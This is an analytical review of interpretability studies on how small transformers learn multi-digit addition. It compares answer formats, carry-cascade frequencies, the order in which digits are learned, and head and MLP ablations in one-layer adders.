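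Quirke and colleagues begin each answer with a sign, as in 555+448=+1003. The sign is informative for a network that also subtracts, and some heads attend to it when the network writes the later digits. In pure addition the sign is always a plus, and adding it to the format of their one-layer network changed neither the accuracy nor the method. They also tried replacing the equals sign with the spelled-out word "equals" to give the network more steps between the end of the question and the first answer digit, but that didn't help either.

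The architecture explains both failures. In a one-layer network, a head reads only the embeddings of earlier tokens, so an extra position whose token never varies can't store an intermediate result for a later position to read. An answer digit varies from sum to sum and, once written, enters the network again as input, so later positions can read a result from it. This makes the reversed format much easier. Quirke and colleagues had no success with four or five heads instead of three, or with two layers of two heads. The smallest network that made a large difference had two layers and three heads.

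Kruthoff's networks fill in the answer digits in parallel, at three equals signs that serve as blanks, so they can't look back at earlier answer digits and the output order doesn't matter. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) instead uses an interleaved format, which presents one digit pair at a time, starting with the units, and requires the answer digit before the next pair appears. The network has to remember the carry between columns, much as a pupil does on paper. Among the formats here that don't print the carries, this one comes closest to prescribing the school method.

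### Spaces between the digits

Extra tokens did nothing for a one-layer adder, but in a deeper network they may matter a great deal. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer decoders with 4.8 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers. The numbers had leading zeros, the answer was in the plain format, and there were no intermediate steps. The task is multiplication, but it ends in a column addition. If S_c is the total of the digit products that belong to column c, and γ_c is the carry into that column, then the answer digit and the next carry are

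d_c = (S_c + γ_c) mod 10

γ_{c+1} = ⌊(S_c + γ_c)/10⌋

This is the recurrence for addition with larger quantities. The carry-in reached 30 in their data.

With a space between neighbouring digits, three networks got 89, 80 and 78 per cent of products exactly right. The one network trained without spaces got 1 per cent exactly right and never got the middle digits right. With only one run, unlucky starting weights could account for some of the difference, but probably not for most of it, since all three runs with spaces reached at least 78 per cent.

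Satariyan and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A decoder predicts each token from the position before it. In the compact format, the vector at a digit's position has to represent that digit and also be used to predict the next one. With spaces, each answer digit is predicted from a position that has no digit to represent, which they call its prediction slot. They haven't yet distinguished this explanation from others. Spaces also roughly double the number of positions at which the network can compute, and may make the columns easier to line up. Putting spaces only in the answer, or only in the question, would help to tell these explanations apart.

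In the networks that learned the task, the vectors at each prediction slot form a ring, or part of one, when plotted along their leading directions. In the fourth layer, the vectors are ordered around the ring by carry-in. Products with no carries occupy a short arc, while those with many different carries fill most of the ring. By the last layer, the vectors are grouped by answer digit instead.

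To test whether the network uses the ring, Satariyan and colleagues took pairs of products with different carries into the same column but, nearly always, the same S_c. They copied the vector at the prediction slot from one product to the other and counted how often the digit changed to the one implied by the copied carry. For column 3, with a carry of 5 replacing a carry of 10, this worked in 46, 67 and 84 per cent of cases after the third, fourth and fifth layers. In the first two layers, no position exceeded 11 per cent. Matching the products was essential, since in a similar test on column 4, copying worked 85 to 95 per cent of the time for matched pairs, but copying an average vector from unmatched products worked about 10 per cent of the time.

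Patching one layer at a time gave a different result for column 4. In the third and fourth layers, its carry-in was available at the slot for column 5, which comes just before column 4's slot in the plain format, and patching there worked in 36 to 39 per cent of cases. Patching column 4's own slot had an effect only in the fifth layer, and worked there in just 15 per cent of cases. Column 5 also needs this carry, because it influences the carry out of column 4. So the network seems to pass the carry from a higher column's slot to a lower one, which is the opposite direction to the school method, even though the carry has the value the school method would give.

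Because the pairs are matched on S_c, a successful patch shows only that the slot holds either the carry or the total S_c + γ_c. Pairs whose S_c differs modulo 10 could distinguish the two. Each picture of a ring comes from a single network, and all the networks have the same size and design. The remaining errors, mostly off by one in the middle columns, fit a slightly wrong carry and a slightly wrong angle on the network's circle of digits equally well.

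The study is at most suggestive for addition, where the carry is only 0 or 1 rather than a value from a wide range. The networks of Quirke and colleagues add almost perfectly with no spaces between their digits, so separators evidently aren't necessary for learning carries in general. They may help when many quantities are combined in one column.

### Whether the format gives the method away

A sceptic could say that these choices decide the outcome. If researchers split the numbers into digits, line up the columns, put the units first and perhaps print each carry, then finding carries inside the network isn't much of a discovery. I think this objection is right about scratchpads, which print the carries.

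Satariyan and colleagues left out written steps because these put the computation in the output, and "there is nothing left to find inside the network". With written steps, their network reached 100 per cent accuracy within 13,000 training steps.

The reversed format is a less clear case because it lets a network use the look-back rule but doesn't require it. The whole question stays visible, so a network could work out every carry from the question and ignore the digits it has already written. A researcher can tell which method a network uses, without examining its internals, by changing a digit it has written. In reversed format, the answer to 555 + 448 begins 3, 0. Suppose the researcher changes the 0 to a 9 and lets the network continue. A network that looks back finds a column that sums to 9 with a 9 in the answer, infers that there is no carry, and writes 9 next. A network that works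 from the question still writes 0. The results of Zhao and colleagues are also evidence against the idea that the format determines the method, since their reversed-format networks could have used the local rule but still learned from the other end.

The objection has little force against the plain format and Kruthoff's parallel blanks. The plain format works against the school method because the first digit the network writes can depend on the last carry. Quirke and colleagues still found resolved carries inside plain-format networks that solve cascades such as 5555555555 + 4444444448. The output order didn't put those carries there, but it did rule out finishing each column before starting the next. Carries in such a network are therefore better evidence that it uses the school method's variables than that it follows the method's sequence of steps.

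Part of the objection applies to every format, because digit tokens split each number into places and padding lines the places up. A small network given this input doesn't have to discover either step. Finding that it carries therefore doesn't show that a learner with whole numbers as tokens would come to add column by column.

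## Sorting questions by carry pattern and following how each kind is learned

A network that adds only approximately can appear to add exactly if its test contains too few hard questions. Researchers testing the carry hypothesis therefore need to know how often each carry pattern occurs and measure accuracy on each pattern separately.

### How quickly long cascades become rare

When both digits of a column are uniformly random, the column makes a carry with probability 0.45, sums to 9 with probability 0.10, and sums to 8 or less with probability 0.45.

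Let p_i be the probability that column i receives a carry. Then p_0 = 0 and

p_{i+1} = 0.45 + 0.1p_i

which gives 0.45, 0.495, 0.4995 and so on, approaching one half. In a long sum, about 90 per cent of the carries that reach a column come from the column immediately to its right. Another 9 per cent pass through one column that sums to 9, and 0.9 per cent pass through two.

For a carry to pass through at least k columns, one column must make a carry and the next k columns to its left must each sum to 9. This has probability 0.45 × 0.1^k for each possible starting column, and an n-digit sum has n − k of those. The expected number of such cascades is therefore (n − k) × 0.45 × 0.1^k, which is almost the same as the probability of finding one when k is 2 or more. (The first row of the table corrects for sums that contain several.)

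| Columns the carry passes through | 3-digit sums | 5-digit sums | 10-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 5.7 | 1 in 2.8 |
| At least 2 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 74 | 1 in 28 |
| At least 3 | – | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 320 |
| At least 4 | – | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| At least 6 | – | – | 1 in 560,000 |
| 9 | – | – | 1 in 2.2 billion |

Quirke and colleagues test each network on a million questions and credit it with 99.999 per cent accuracy if it gets fewer than ten wrong. A million random ten-digit sums contain about two in which a carry passes through six or more columns, so a network that failed on all such carries would make about two errors and still pass. Quirke and colleagues say the deepest cascades occur in about 3 in 10,000 ten-digit questions. That rate fits carries that pass through at least four columns, but it is far too high for a carry that crosses the whole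 number.

The simplest questions, those with no carries, also become rare as the numbers get longer. A sum has no carries only if every column sums to 9 or less, which has probability 0.55^n for n-digit numbers. This is 5 per cent for five-digit sums and 0.25 per cent for ten-digit sums.

### Kruthoff's classes

Kruthoff sorts three-digit sums into five classes. Kruthoff numbers positions from the left, starting at 0, so position 1 is the tens column and position 2 is the units column. The hundreds column never produces a carry because every total is below 1000. The shares below come from counting digit combinations among all 500,500 sums.

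| Class | Units column | Tens column | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 9 or less | 9 or less | 123 + 456 | 33.2% |
| Carry from the tens only | 9 or less | 10 or more | 152 + 273 | 22.3% |
| Carry from the units only | 10 or more | 8 or less | 127 + 235 | 22.3% |
| Both columns make a carry | 10 or more | 10 or more | 157 + 265 | 18.2% |
| Cascade | 10 or more | exactly 9 | 157 + 246 | 4.0% |

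A network that failed on every cascade would still get 96 per cent of these sums right, but the class scores would make the failure obvious. The opposite mistake would be harder to identify from those scores. Suppose a network always carried from a column whose digits sum to 9, even when no carry came in. It would get every cascade right but fail on sums such as 152 + 245, which belong to the no-carry class. About a third of that class has a column sum of 9 in the units, the tens or both, so the class score would fall to about 67 per cent without showing why.

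Kruthoff needs thirteen classes to sort four-digit sums by carry pattern. If no carry comes into a column, there are two cases, because the column either makes a carry or doesn't. If a carry does come in, there are three: the digits sum to less than 9, to exactly 9 (which makes a carry only because one came in), or to more than 9. Applying this column by column gives 2 classes for two-digit sums, 5, 13, 34 and 89 for three to six digits, and 4,181 for ten digits. Full sorting is therefore practical only for short numbers. The most useful of the thirteen classes, in which a carry passes through two columns, makes up 0.4 per cent of four-digit sums.

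Quirke and Barez use three coarser types: questions that need only base sums, questions that also need a carry from the next column, and questions in which a carry passes through a 9. They report that these make up 61, 33 and 6 per cent of their training data. The percentages can hardly refer to whole questions, since only 5 per cent of random five-digit sums have no carries. If each answer digit is classified separately, random digits give about 61, 36 and 3 per cent, so the reported figures probably describe digits in training data that deliberately includes more of the rarest type.

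### Making rare patterns common

Quirke and colleagues' generator leaves 40 per cent of its questions random and enriches the other 60 per cent with known edge cases, including some for subtraction. To produce cascades, it picks one of the two numbers and changes a random subset of its digits so that those columns sum to 9. For example, it might turn 3847 + 2619 into 3847 + 2159, where the tens and hundreds columns each sum to 9. The carry from the units then passes through both columns, giving 6006.

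If the generator made each column sum to 9 with probability one half and otherwise drew its digits at random, a column would sum to 9 with probability 0.55 and make a carry with probability 0.225. The chance that a given column makes a carry and the next four sum to 9 would rise from 0.000045 to about 0.02, a factor of roughly 460. The generator would also produce many runs of 9s that no carry reaches, as in 3847 + 2151 = 5998. These are just as necessary, because without them a network could learn that a run of 9s always turns into zeros.

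Enrichment can also help separate rarity from difficulty. When Quirke and colleagues gave a one-layer network more cascades to learn from, it trained faster but reached no lower loss (the penalty that training reduces, which rises as the network gives the correct digit less probability). A second layer did help, so a shortage of examples can't have been the main obstacle. In Zarechnev's much smaller adders, by contrast, carry-rich questions seem to have determined whether training succeeded.

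Test sets built to be hard don't always test whether a network can handle a carry that passes through several columns. Zhao and colleagues trained six-layer networks on reversed-format sums of two, three or four numbers below 1000, then tested them on three special sets. In the "hard carry" set, every column passes on the largest possible carry, as in 999 + 999. The two-number network got 99.99 per cent of these right. But most of these columns produce a carry from their own digits, so a network could do well by looking only one column to the right. Another set, with totals within 2 of a multiple of 1000, includes sums such as 890 + 109 = 999 as well as sums where a carry does pass through several columns. The same network got 98.03 per cent of this set right. The second set is a more informative test of the carry hypothesis. The four-number network scored about 95 per cent on both.

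### Base sums before carries

Researchers can also follow each digit and each question type during training. In an early side experiment, reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on five-digit addition. When the network trained on fresh questions, its loss fell in separate sudden drops, one for each answer digit, and the order of the drops varied between runs. When it had only 700 sums to train on, it memorised them first and learned to add much later, a delay known as *grokking*.

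Quirke and Barez tried to explain the separate curves. Their one-layer, plain-format network learned A5 fastest, which is unsurprising because that digit is always 0 or 1. For A1, A2 and A3, they split the curves by question type. The loss started equally high for questions with and without a carry. It then fell quickly for both, with the carry questions lagging, and finally fell slowly for both. They take the lag as evidence that the network learns base sums and carries separately, and that carries depend on base sums.

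This is plausible, but questions with a carry would lag somewhat even without any carry mechanism. Suppose a network can compute the base sum of column 1 but cannot detect carries. It minimizes its loss by splitting its probability between the base sum and the next digit up according to how often a carry arrives, which is 0.55 and 0.45 for random digits. Its loss would be −ln 0.55 = 0.60 on questions without a carry and −ln 0.45 = 0.80 on questions with one. Only a fall below these levels shows that the network has begun to detect carries.

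Quirke and Barez attribute the noise in the curve for cascades to the network's failure on longer cascades. But each training batch has 64 questions, so a type that makes up 6 per cent of questions supplies about four of them, and an average over four questions will be noisy anyway.

The digits' final losses don't fit the school method very well either. A0 ends at 0.001, as expected for a digit that never receives a carry. A1 ends at 0.046, the highest loss, although it needs only one carry and can never be affected by a cascade. The losses are lower for the higher digits, at 0.008 for A2, 0.003 for A3, and less than 0.001 for A4 and A5.

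### Training that resembles human learning

Qiu and colleagues start from research on how people learn arithmetic and ask whether transformers learn it in a similar way. For addition, they trained a one-layer decoder on about 320,000 five-digit sums in the plain format, with uniformly random digits. The model learned A0 much faster than the higher digits. The curves for each type of sum resembled those of Quirke and Barez. Base sums improved first, then single carries, and the curve for cascades was the noisiest.

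They also varied the number of attention heads and tested each network on 10,000 unseen sums. Accuracy was 89.1 per cent with one head, 98.7 with two, 99.9 with three and 100 with four. The middle two scores are close to the shares of five-digit sums in which no carry passes through two columns (98.65 per cent) or three (99.91 per cent). Each added head may therefore have let the network follow carries one column further, though accuracy alone can't establish that. The perfect score doesn't show that the network can handle the longest cascades, since 10,000 random sums contain on average fewer than one carry that passes through four columns. The result conflicts with that of Quirke and colleagues, who gained nothing from a fourth or fifth head in one layer.

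The study tested three human strategies on multiplication and division: working from the units upwards, writing out intermediate steps, and having more mental capacity, which the researchers represented with extra layers. For products of two five-digit numbers, a plain one-layer network got nothing right, and reversing the answer alone didn't help. Extra layers raised accuracy to 79.1 per cent, and extra layers with a reversed answer raised it to 99.9 per cent. In division, which people start from the highest digit, reversing the answer lowered the deeper network's accuracy from 65.1 to 30.1 per cent. This contrast is good evidence that the best order for writing the digits depends on the calculation. The evidence that transformers share cognitive processes with people is weaker, because almost any learner masters easy parts before the parts that depend on them, and adding layers isn't much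 like anything a pupil does.

### Learning from the highest digit down

Zhao and colleagues found nearly the reverse order. They measured the error rate of each answer digit while their main networks learned to add four numbers. In both formats, A3 improved first, then A2, A1 and A0. In the plain format, A1 took about 25,000 training steps and A0 about 40,000. The transitions were sharper in the reversed format.

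The same pattern appeared with other random starting weights, with two other orders of writing the answer, with reversed digits in the question, in networks of up to 100 million parameters, and in sums of only two numbers. With two alternative ways of encoding token positions, reversed-format networks still hadn't learned A0 after more than two million steps. The partial exception was a network whose tokens could attend in both directions. It also learned the higher digits first, but its error on A0 later fell below its error on A1.

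Zhao and colleagues propose an explanation based on which correlations a network can pick up first. Suppose one number in a two-number sum ends in 7. The other number's last digit may be anything, so the 7 alone gives no information about A0. A high leading digit, however, makes a 1 at the front of the answer more likely on its own. Once the network can tell whether the units column made a carry, the 7 becomes informative too. If there was a carry, the other digit was at least 3, so A0 is between 0 and 6. Zhao and colleagues prove the equivalent statements for sums of four numbers using *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. During training, the networks' predictions began to reflect each of these dependencies at about the time the loss for the corresponding digit fell.

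To test the explanation, they then replaced A3 in the training data with a random digit from 0 to 3. The network failed to learn any lower digit, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The random labels themselves might have disrupted training, so in another run they kept the correct answers and ignored the network's errors on A3. After 800,000 steps in the reversed format, the other three digits still had error rates near 90 per cent, the level of random guessing.

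This result is surprising for A0, the last digit of the units column's sum, because A0 needs no carry and comes first in the school method. The difficulty must therefore lie in the base sum. A column of four numbers has 10,000 possible combinations of digits, compared with 100 for two numbers, so a network adding two numbers could learn the base sum much more easily, as a small table. That may be why Qiu and colleagues saw A0 learned first. It can't be the whole explanation, because the two-number networks of Zhao and colleagues also learned from the top down. Those networks had six layers instead of one and added shorter numbers, and no experiment has yet isolated which difference matters.

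In the reversed format, a network could recover earlier carries from the answer digits it has already written. But when Zhao and colleagues randomised A1 in another of these interventions, the network still learned A2 and A3. It must have worked out the carries from the question, since the written A1 was useless. A network trained on correct answers may still use the written digits, but evidently they aren't necessary.

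The size of the errors also suggests that the network was not adding column by column. Early in training, its answers missed the true total by up to several hundred. By about 60,000 steps, the errors were mostly within 20. This resembled a rough estimate that was gradually refined.

### Learning where to look

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, also found that the top digit was learned first. They trained small transformers on several tasks, including reversed-format sums of two numbers with up to four digits. The loss stayed nearly flat for a long period and then dropped sharply. During the flat period, the network already predicted the top digit, which it writes last, but failed on the rest.

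The top digit is 1 if the highest column makes a carry by itself and 0 if that column sums to 8 or less. If the column sums to 9, the top digit depends on whether a carry comes in from the column to its right, and a guess is right about half the time. A network that reads only the highest digit pair can therefore get the top digit right in about 95 per cent of random sums, so early success on this digit is not evidence that the network is passing carries between columns.

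Gopalani and Hu used a simpler task, adding neighbouring numbers in a sequence modulo 17, to find out what was slow to develop during the flat period. Attention to the correct positions was growing before the loss fell. Multiplying the attention weights at those positions by ten shortened the flat period. Starting with fully trained attention removed it, but starting with a trained MLP layer did not. If addition works the same way, the main delay is in learning which digits to combine, and the arithmetic follows quickly. They also measured attention growing gradually in the addition network, but didn't repeat the interventions there.

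| Study | Layers | Sums | Answer format | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and Barez | 1 | Two five-digit numbers | Plain | A5 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1 | Two five-digit numbers | Plain | A0 |
| Gopalani and Hu | 1 or 2 | Two numbers of up to four digits | Reversed | Top digit |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 | Four three-digit numbers | Plain and reversed | A3, then downwards |

### What the order of learning can establish

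The school method and every lookahead method combine base sums with some form of carry, so learning base sums before carries fits them all equally well. The order therefore supports the claim that networks split addition into these parts, but it doesn't show how the trained network combines them. Networks learn questions that need cascades late partly because they see few of them, so only learning curves from data with balanced question types can show that these questions are harder to learn.

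Learning from the highest digit down is more informative about the intermediate stages of training. A network that predicts A3 well but A0 no better than chance can't be completing the columns from right to left. It might still detect some carries, because detecting whether a column's sum reaches 10 doesn't require knowing the sum's last digit. Later training could also replace the early estimate with an exact method. Zhao and colleagues studied only inputs and outputs, and they state that their analysis doesn't reveal the circuits that produce the outputs.

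Kruthoff's work suggests a way to connect the two kinds of evidence. After every pass through the training data, Kruthoff removed the final MLP layer of a two-layer network and recorded its accuracy on each of the five classes. If that layer only adds carries, removing it should corrupt only the digits that receive a carry. The results began to match this pattern more closely early in training, when the test loss curve visibly bent, and their correlation with it eventually reached 0.98. The ablations link the bend, which could otherwise have had many explanations, to the final MLP layer starting to specialise in carries.

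## Taking apart one-layer models

A one-layer transformer has one round of attention followed by one MLP, so researchers have few places to search for its method of adding. It also has the most trouble adding exactly in the plain format, because it must write the highest digit first and has no second layer to pass a carry along. A good explanation of such a network should therefore show how it gets most sums right and predict which ones it gets wrong. Quirke and Barez proposed such an explanation for five-digit addition in 2023.

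### The double staircase

The network is a decoder with three attention heads. A complete sum, such as 54321+77779=132100, is 18 tokens long, and the network has to produce A5, the first digit of the answer, as soon as it reaches the equals sign. Every training batch contained fresh questions, with long carry cascades more common than they would be by chance.

Quirke and Barez first plotted where each head attends. From the equals sign onwards, a head attends to both digits of one column, then moves one column to the right at each step. Since one number follows the other in the question, the plot shows two parallel flights of steps, which they call a double staircase. The three heads are one step apart. When the network produces A3, one head reads column 3, another reads column 2 and another reads column 1. One step later, the same heads read columns 2, 1 and 0. It helps to name them by what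 they read: the *own-column head*, the *next-column head* and the *far-column head*. (Quirke and Barez number them third, second and first.)

Networks that add ten-digit and fifteen-digit numbers have the same staircase, also three columns wide. The number of heads affects the pattern more than the number of digits does. With two heads, one head attends to several digit pairs at once. With four, two heads follow the same staircase, and ablating either raises the loss, so they seem to perform one task together. Quirke and Barez chose to study three heads because that pattern was the easiest to interpret. The arrangement of one head per column is therefore partly a result of their choice, and other one-layer adders may be less neatly organized.

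### What the ablations show

Quirke and Barez then ablated the residual stream at one token position at a time. Ablating any of the first eleven positions, or the last one, left the loss at 0.07. Ablating any of the six positions from the equals sign to A1 raised it to between 0.32 and 1.18. They concluded that the network does all its computation in these six positions, and that it calculates each answer digit one step before writing it.

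This is true, but a one-layer decoder can't work in any other way, because a result can reach a later position only as a written answer digit. The network could therefore never use a make-carry it computed while reading the question. Quirke and Barez thought it could have worked out make-carries at that stage, and suggested that training favours a more compact calculation. These ablations confirm a consequence of the architecture and provide little evidence about what the network learned.

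Ablating single heads is more informative. On questions that need only base sums, replacing the output of the next-column or far-column head with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08, while doing the same to the own-column head raised it to 3.7. (An appendix gives slightly different figures, 4.7 for one head and less than 0.07 for the other two.) A network that spread its probability evenly over the ten digits would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so without its own-column head this network gave wrong digits high probability. The own-column head evidently supplies the base sum.

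Base-sum questions have no carries, so this test can't show what the other two heads do. For A3 in general, Quirke and Barez report that ablating the own-column head does the most damage, ablating the next-column head does less, and ablating the far-column head does little. That order matches how often each column affects A3. With random digits, column 2 makes a carry in 45 per cent of sums. Column 1 changes A3 only if it makes a carry and column 2 sums to 9, which happens in 4.5 per cent of sums.

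The best evidence for the account comes from a second network, which Quirke and Barez trained with a different random start, a different optimiser and a plus sign at the front of the answer. They ablated each head at each position and recorded which answer digits went wrong. All three heads mattered for A5, A4, A3 and A2, two mattered for A1, and only one mattered for A0. An adder that computes each digit from its own column and the next two to the right should need fewer heads for the last two digits, because A1 has only one column to its right and A0 has none. An automated search also found heads that compute base sums, make-carries and sums of 9, although it couldn't identify the purpose of every component.

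Qiu and colleagues ran a fuller set of head ablations, but on multiplication. Their one-layer, three-head network multiplied a long number by a single digit and wrote the units digit first. They ablated each head on each of three question types.

| Question type | No ablation | Head 0 ablated | Head 1 ablated | Head 2 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base product only | 0.000 | 0.315 | 0.632 | 5.552 |
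| Carry from the next column | 0.001 | 7.846 | 0.979 | 1.258 |
| Carry passed on through a column | 0.002 | 0.784 | 6.161 | 1.116 |

Each question type depends mostly on a different head, which is stronger evidence of specialisation than a single row would be. But Qiu and colleagues count a rise in loss from 0.001 to 1.258 as a minor impact. At a loss of 1.258, the network typically gives the right digit a probability of about 0.28, so the heads are less specialised than that label suggests.

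### How the network gets A3 from three columns

To produce A3 in 2563 + 1481 = 4044, the own-column head reads the 2 and the 1 in column 3, which have a base sum of 3. The next-column head reads the 5 and the 4 in column 2. They sum to 9, so that column will pass on a carry if it receives one. The far-column head reads the 6 and the 8 in column 1, which make a carry. The carry passes through column 2 into column 3, so A3 is 4.

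Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP performs the last step as a lookup. The far column has two possible states, carry or no carry. The next column has three, which are a carry, a sum of 9, or neither. The base sum has ten possible values. This gives 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations, and the MLP would store the right answer digit for each. The answer digit is the base sum in 30 of them and one higher in the other 30, with 9 wrapping around to 0. They argue that their MLP is large enough to store all 60 without interference, but they say they haven't proved that it does so, and they leave a detailed ablation study of the MLP to future work.

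Their description also has the far-column head calculate the make-carry of column 1, a task that attention is poorly suited to. If a head always splits its attention evenly between two digits, its output is the average of two vectors, one for each digit. This average can indicate how large the column sum is, but it can't act as a yes-or-no signal for a carry, because such a signal would have to be the sum of a separate contribution from each digit. If that sum gives "no carry" for 0 + 0, 5 + 0 and 0 + 5, it must also give "no carry" for 5 + 5, which does make a carry. Unless the attention weights vary with the digits in just the right way, the MLP has to recognise the carry. The 60-entry table may therefore correctly describe what the network computes for A3, but the MLP probably receives three rough column sums instead of three discrete labels.

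### Why 45 + 55 works and 445 + 555 fails

In 45 + 55 = 100, only the digit A2 depends on a cascade. Column 2 is empty, column 1 sums to 9, and column 0 produces a carry. The network can use all three columns to compute A2, so it can output the 1.

In 445 + 555 = 1000, the same carry has to move one column further. To produce A3, the heads read columns 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 0, 9 and 9. No head reads column 0 at that step, so the lookup misses the carry that starts there and returns 0. The lower digits are all correct because the heads can reach column 0 when the network produces them. The network should therefore output all zeros. The same failure in 2567 + 1434 = 4001 would give 3001.

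Quirke and Barez found low loss on sums such as 45 + 55 and high loss on sums such as 445 + 555. They say their analysis predicted this failure before they confirmed it by experiment. One of their tables seems to conflict with this account. It lists final losses of 0.021 for base-sum questions, 0.001 for questions with a simple carry, and less than 0.001 for questions where a carry passes through a 9, which is the reverse of the order the account implies. They call these figures uninformative because the three types occur at such different rates. More likely, the last category mixes short cascades, which the network can handle, with long ones, which it can't. Either way, counting wrong answers would be a better test.

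### Predicted and observed error rates

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) started from this one-layer design and asked what it would take to add exactly. Their paper, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, was the first version of their study of addition and subtraction. The one-layer network that got 12,621 of a million five-digit sums wrong is a three-head version that Quirke and colleagues retrained for the 2026 revision.

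Neither study predicts how many errors there should be. For random digits, the number can be predicted from how often cascades of each length occur, because a network that checks only k lower columns fails when a carry passes through at least k columns.

| Lower columns that the network checks | Expected wrong answers per million |
|---|---|
| None | 950,000 |
| One | 174,000 |
| Two | 13,500 |
| Two, but three for A5 | 9,000 |
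| Three | 900 |
| Four | 45 |

The observed number is close to the two-column prediction and far from the one-column and three-column predictions. This supports Quirke and Barez's account, especially since their pseudocode, which checks two columns, was published before the count. But the comparison depends on two assumptions.

One assumption is that the test digits were uniformly random. The questions could instead have come from the training generator, which enriches 60 per cent of its questions with columns that sum to 9. If it changes each column of those questions with probability one half, a network with a two-column lookahead would fail on about 13 per cent of all questions. An error rate of 1.26 per cent would then suggest a four-column lookahead, which would fail on about 1.2 per cent. The training loss makes this unlikely, because it ended at 0.094, while a well-trained network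 with a four-column lookahead could reach about 0.005 on such questions. Uniform test digits and a two-column lookahead fit both the error rate and the training loss better.

The other assumption, that the network uses the same rule for every answer digit, is probably false. Quirke and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 1.24 to 1.28 per cent for the error rate, which is below the 1.35 per cent that the two-column rule predicts. Applying the rule imperfectly would have added errors, so the network must sometimes get a sum right that the rule gets wrong.

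This most likely happens at A5. Column 5 has no digits, so A5 doesn't need a base sum, and all three heads can check columns 4, 3 and 2 for carries. If they did this perfectly, the error rate would fall to 0.90 per cent. The observed rate lies between the two predictions, as it would if the network used the third column only some of the time. Quirke and colleagues found that the retrained network used 15 of the 18 possible combinations of a head and a position, which fits this explanation. If each head reads one column, a strict two-column rule needs 14 combinations, and a third column for A5 makes 15.

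Quirke and Barez noticed that the network learned A5 and A4 faster than the middle digits. They suspected a better algorithm for both, but hadn't worked it out. They thought A4 might benefit from extra work at the equals sign, where the network produces A5. In a one-layer network, that work can help with A4 only through A5. If column 4 sums to 9, an A5 of 1 means that a carry came in, so A4 must be 0, while an A5 of 0 means that A4 must be 9. The network could therefore get A4 from A5 without checking lower columns, but only in the one in ten additions where column 4 sums to 9.

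The printed examples make this less clear. The revised paper's example, 0901 for 555 + 446, fits a one-column lookahead. The earlier version says that the network can carry up to two digits across, as a two-column lookahead does, but its example of a wrong answer is 144 + 56 = 110. One-column lookahead would give 100, and two-column lookahead would give the correct answer, 200. The paper also prints the correct answer as 210 in one place, so the examples are probably careless, and a count over a million sums is much better evidence.

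A matching total can still be misleading. *Fixed-width addition transformer*, by the Hugging Face user melephant, describes another one-layer decoder, which gets 99.32 per cent of its four-digit validation sums exactly right. That is close to the 99.10 per cent that a two-column lookahead should get on random four-digit sums, but the results by question type don't fit. The network scored 97.27 per cent both on sums with carry chains and on sums with no carries, which a truncated lookahead never gets wrong. The percentages look like seven errors in each set of 256 questions, and a carry that travelled too far can't explain the errors in the no-carry set. The 12,621 failures would be stronger evidence if Quirke and colleagues had also sorted them by cascade length.

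A three-head, one-layer design doesn't always produce the same lookahead either. Qiu and colleagues say that the heads in their addition network cover only three adjacent columns, which is why it does poorly on cascades. A network limited to three digit pairs for each answer digit could get at most about 99.1 per cent of random five-digit sums right. Theirs got 99.9 per cent, or about 10 errors in 10,000 questions, whereas that limit would produce at least about 90. At least one of its heads must therefore have used information from another column, even if the attention plots didn't make that obvious.

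### Kruthoff's one-layer encoders

Kruthoff also began with one-layer networks but reached a different conclusion. Kruthoff trained six two-head encoders on three-digit addition, each from a different random start, and none learned to add perfectly.

Partway through training, the loss fell suddenly and accuracy rose. At the same time, staircase patterns appeared in the attention, linking the two digits of a column and bringing them to the matching answer position. The two heads could make this change at different times. When Kruthoff trained on fewer sums with much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, all six runs also showed the transition. With no weight decay, results varied widely between runs, and in some the test loss eventually began to rise. Gopalani and Hu, by contrast, saw attention build up gradually before the loss dropped. Both results still suggest that finding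 the right digits to combine is a large part of what a small adder has to learn.

Kruthoff describes the attention step as a literal but naive addition of the vectors for the two digits. It is naive because 2 + 1 and 3 + 0 give different vectors even though both sums are 3, so the rest of the network has to correct for the difference. The same limitation applies to Quirke and Barez's heads, which is another reason to think their MLP does more than look up finished labels.

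Kruthoff then made PCA plots of the vectors after attention and after the MLP. After attention, the sums formed rough groups by whether the digits in a column added up to 10 or more. Within these groups, the vectors were arranged by answer digit, in order from 0 to 9, although the training data doesn't specify that 4 comes between 3 and 5. The clusters were fairly compact for the units column, which never receives a carry, but spread out and overlapping for the tens and hundreds columns.

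In the plots for the one-layer network, the sums never grouped by whether a column needed a carry from the column to its right. Kruthoff concluded from this that the network does not implement the carry method. The two-layer networks do separate their sums this way.

### How far the two accounts disagree

In Quirke and Barez's lookup account, the MLP goes straight from the digit pairs to the answer digit. The network has no stage where it has worked out the carry but not yet added it, so a resolved carry never has to exist as a separate signal. Any such signal would be in the middle of the MLP, whereas Kruthoff looked at the vectors before and after that layer. The lookup account therefore predicts what Kruthoff found, which was groups for make-carries but none for carry-ins. This result is good evidence against a network that performs the school method as separate steps, but not against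 one that uses carries in some other way.

The plots may also have missed something. Some had a spiral shape, which Kruthoff takes as a sign that a method able to follow curves would work better. In some two-layer networks, the carry lay outside the two leading directions. The conclusion about one-layer networks would therefore be firmer if someone also searched their lesser directions or trained a probe to detect the carry-in.

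The networks may still differ in what they learned. Kruthoff's networks have two heads, so if each head reads one column, A2 can depend on columns 2 and 1 but not on column 0. A longer lookahead is still possible with two heads, since one head in Quirke and Barez's two-head version read several columns, and the two-head network of Qiu and colleagues got 98.7 per cent of five-digit sums right. But that network was much larger, with an MLP 2,048 units wide compared with 128 in Kruthoff's, and a narrow MLP may be too small to separate several columns that arrive mixed together.

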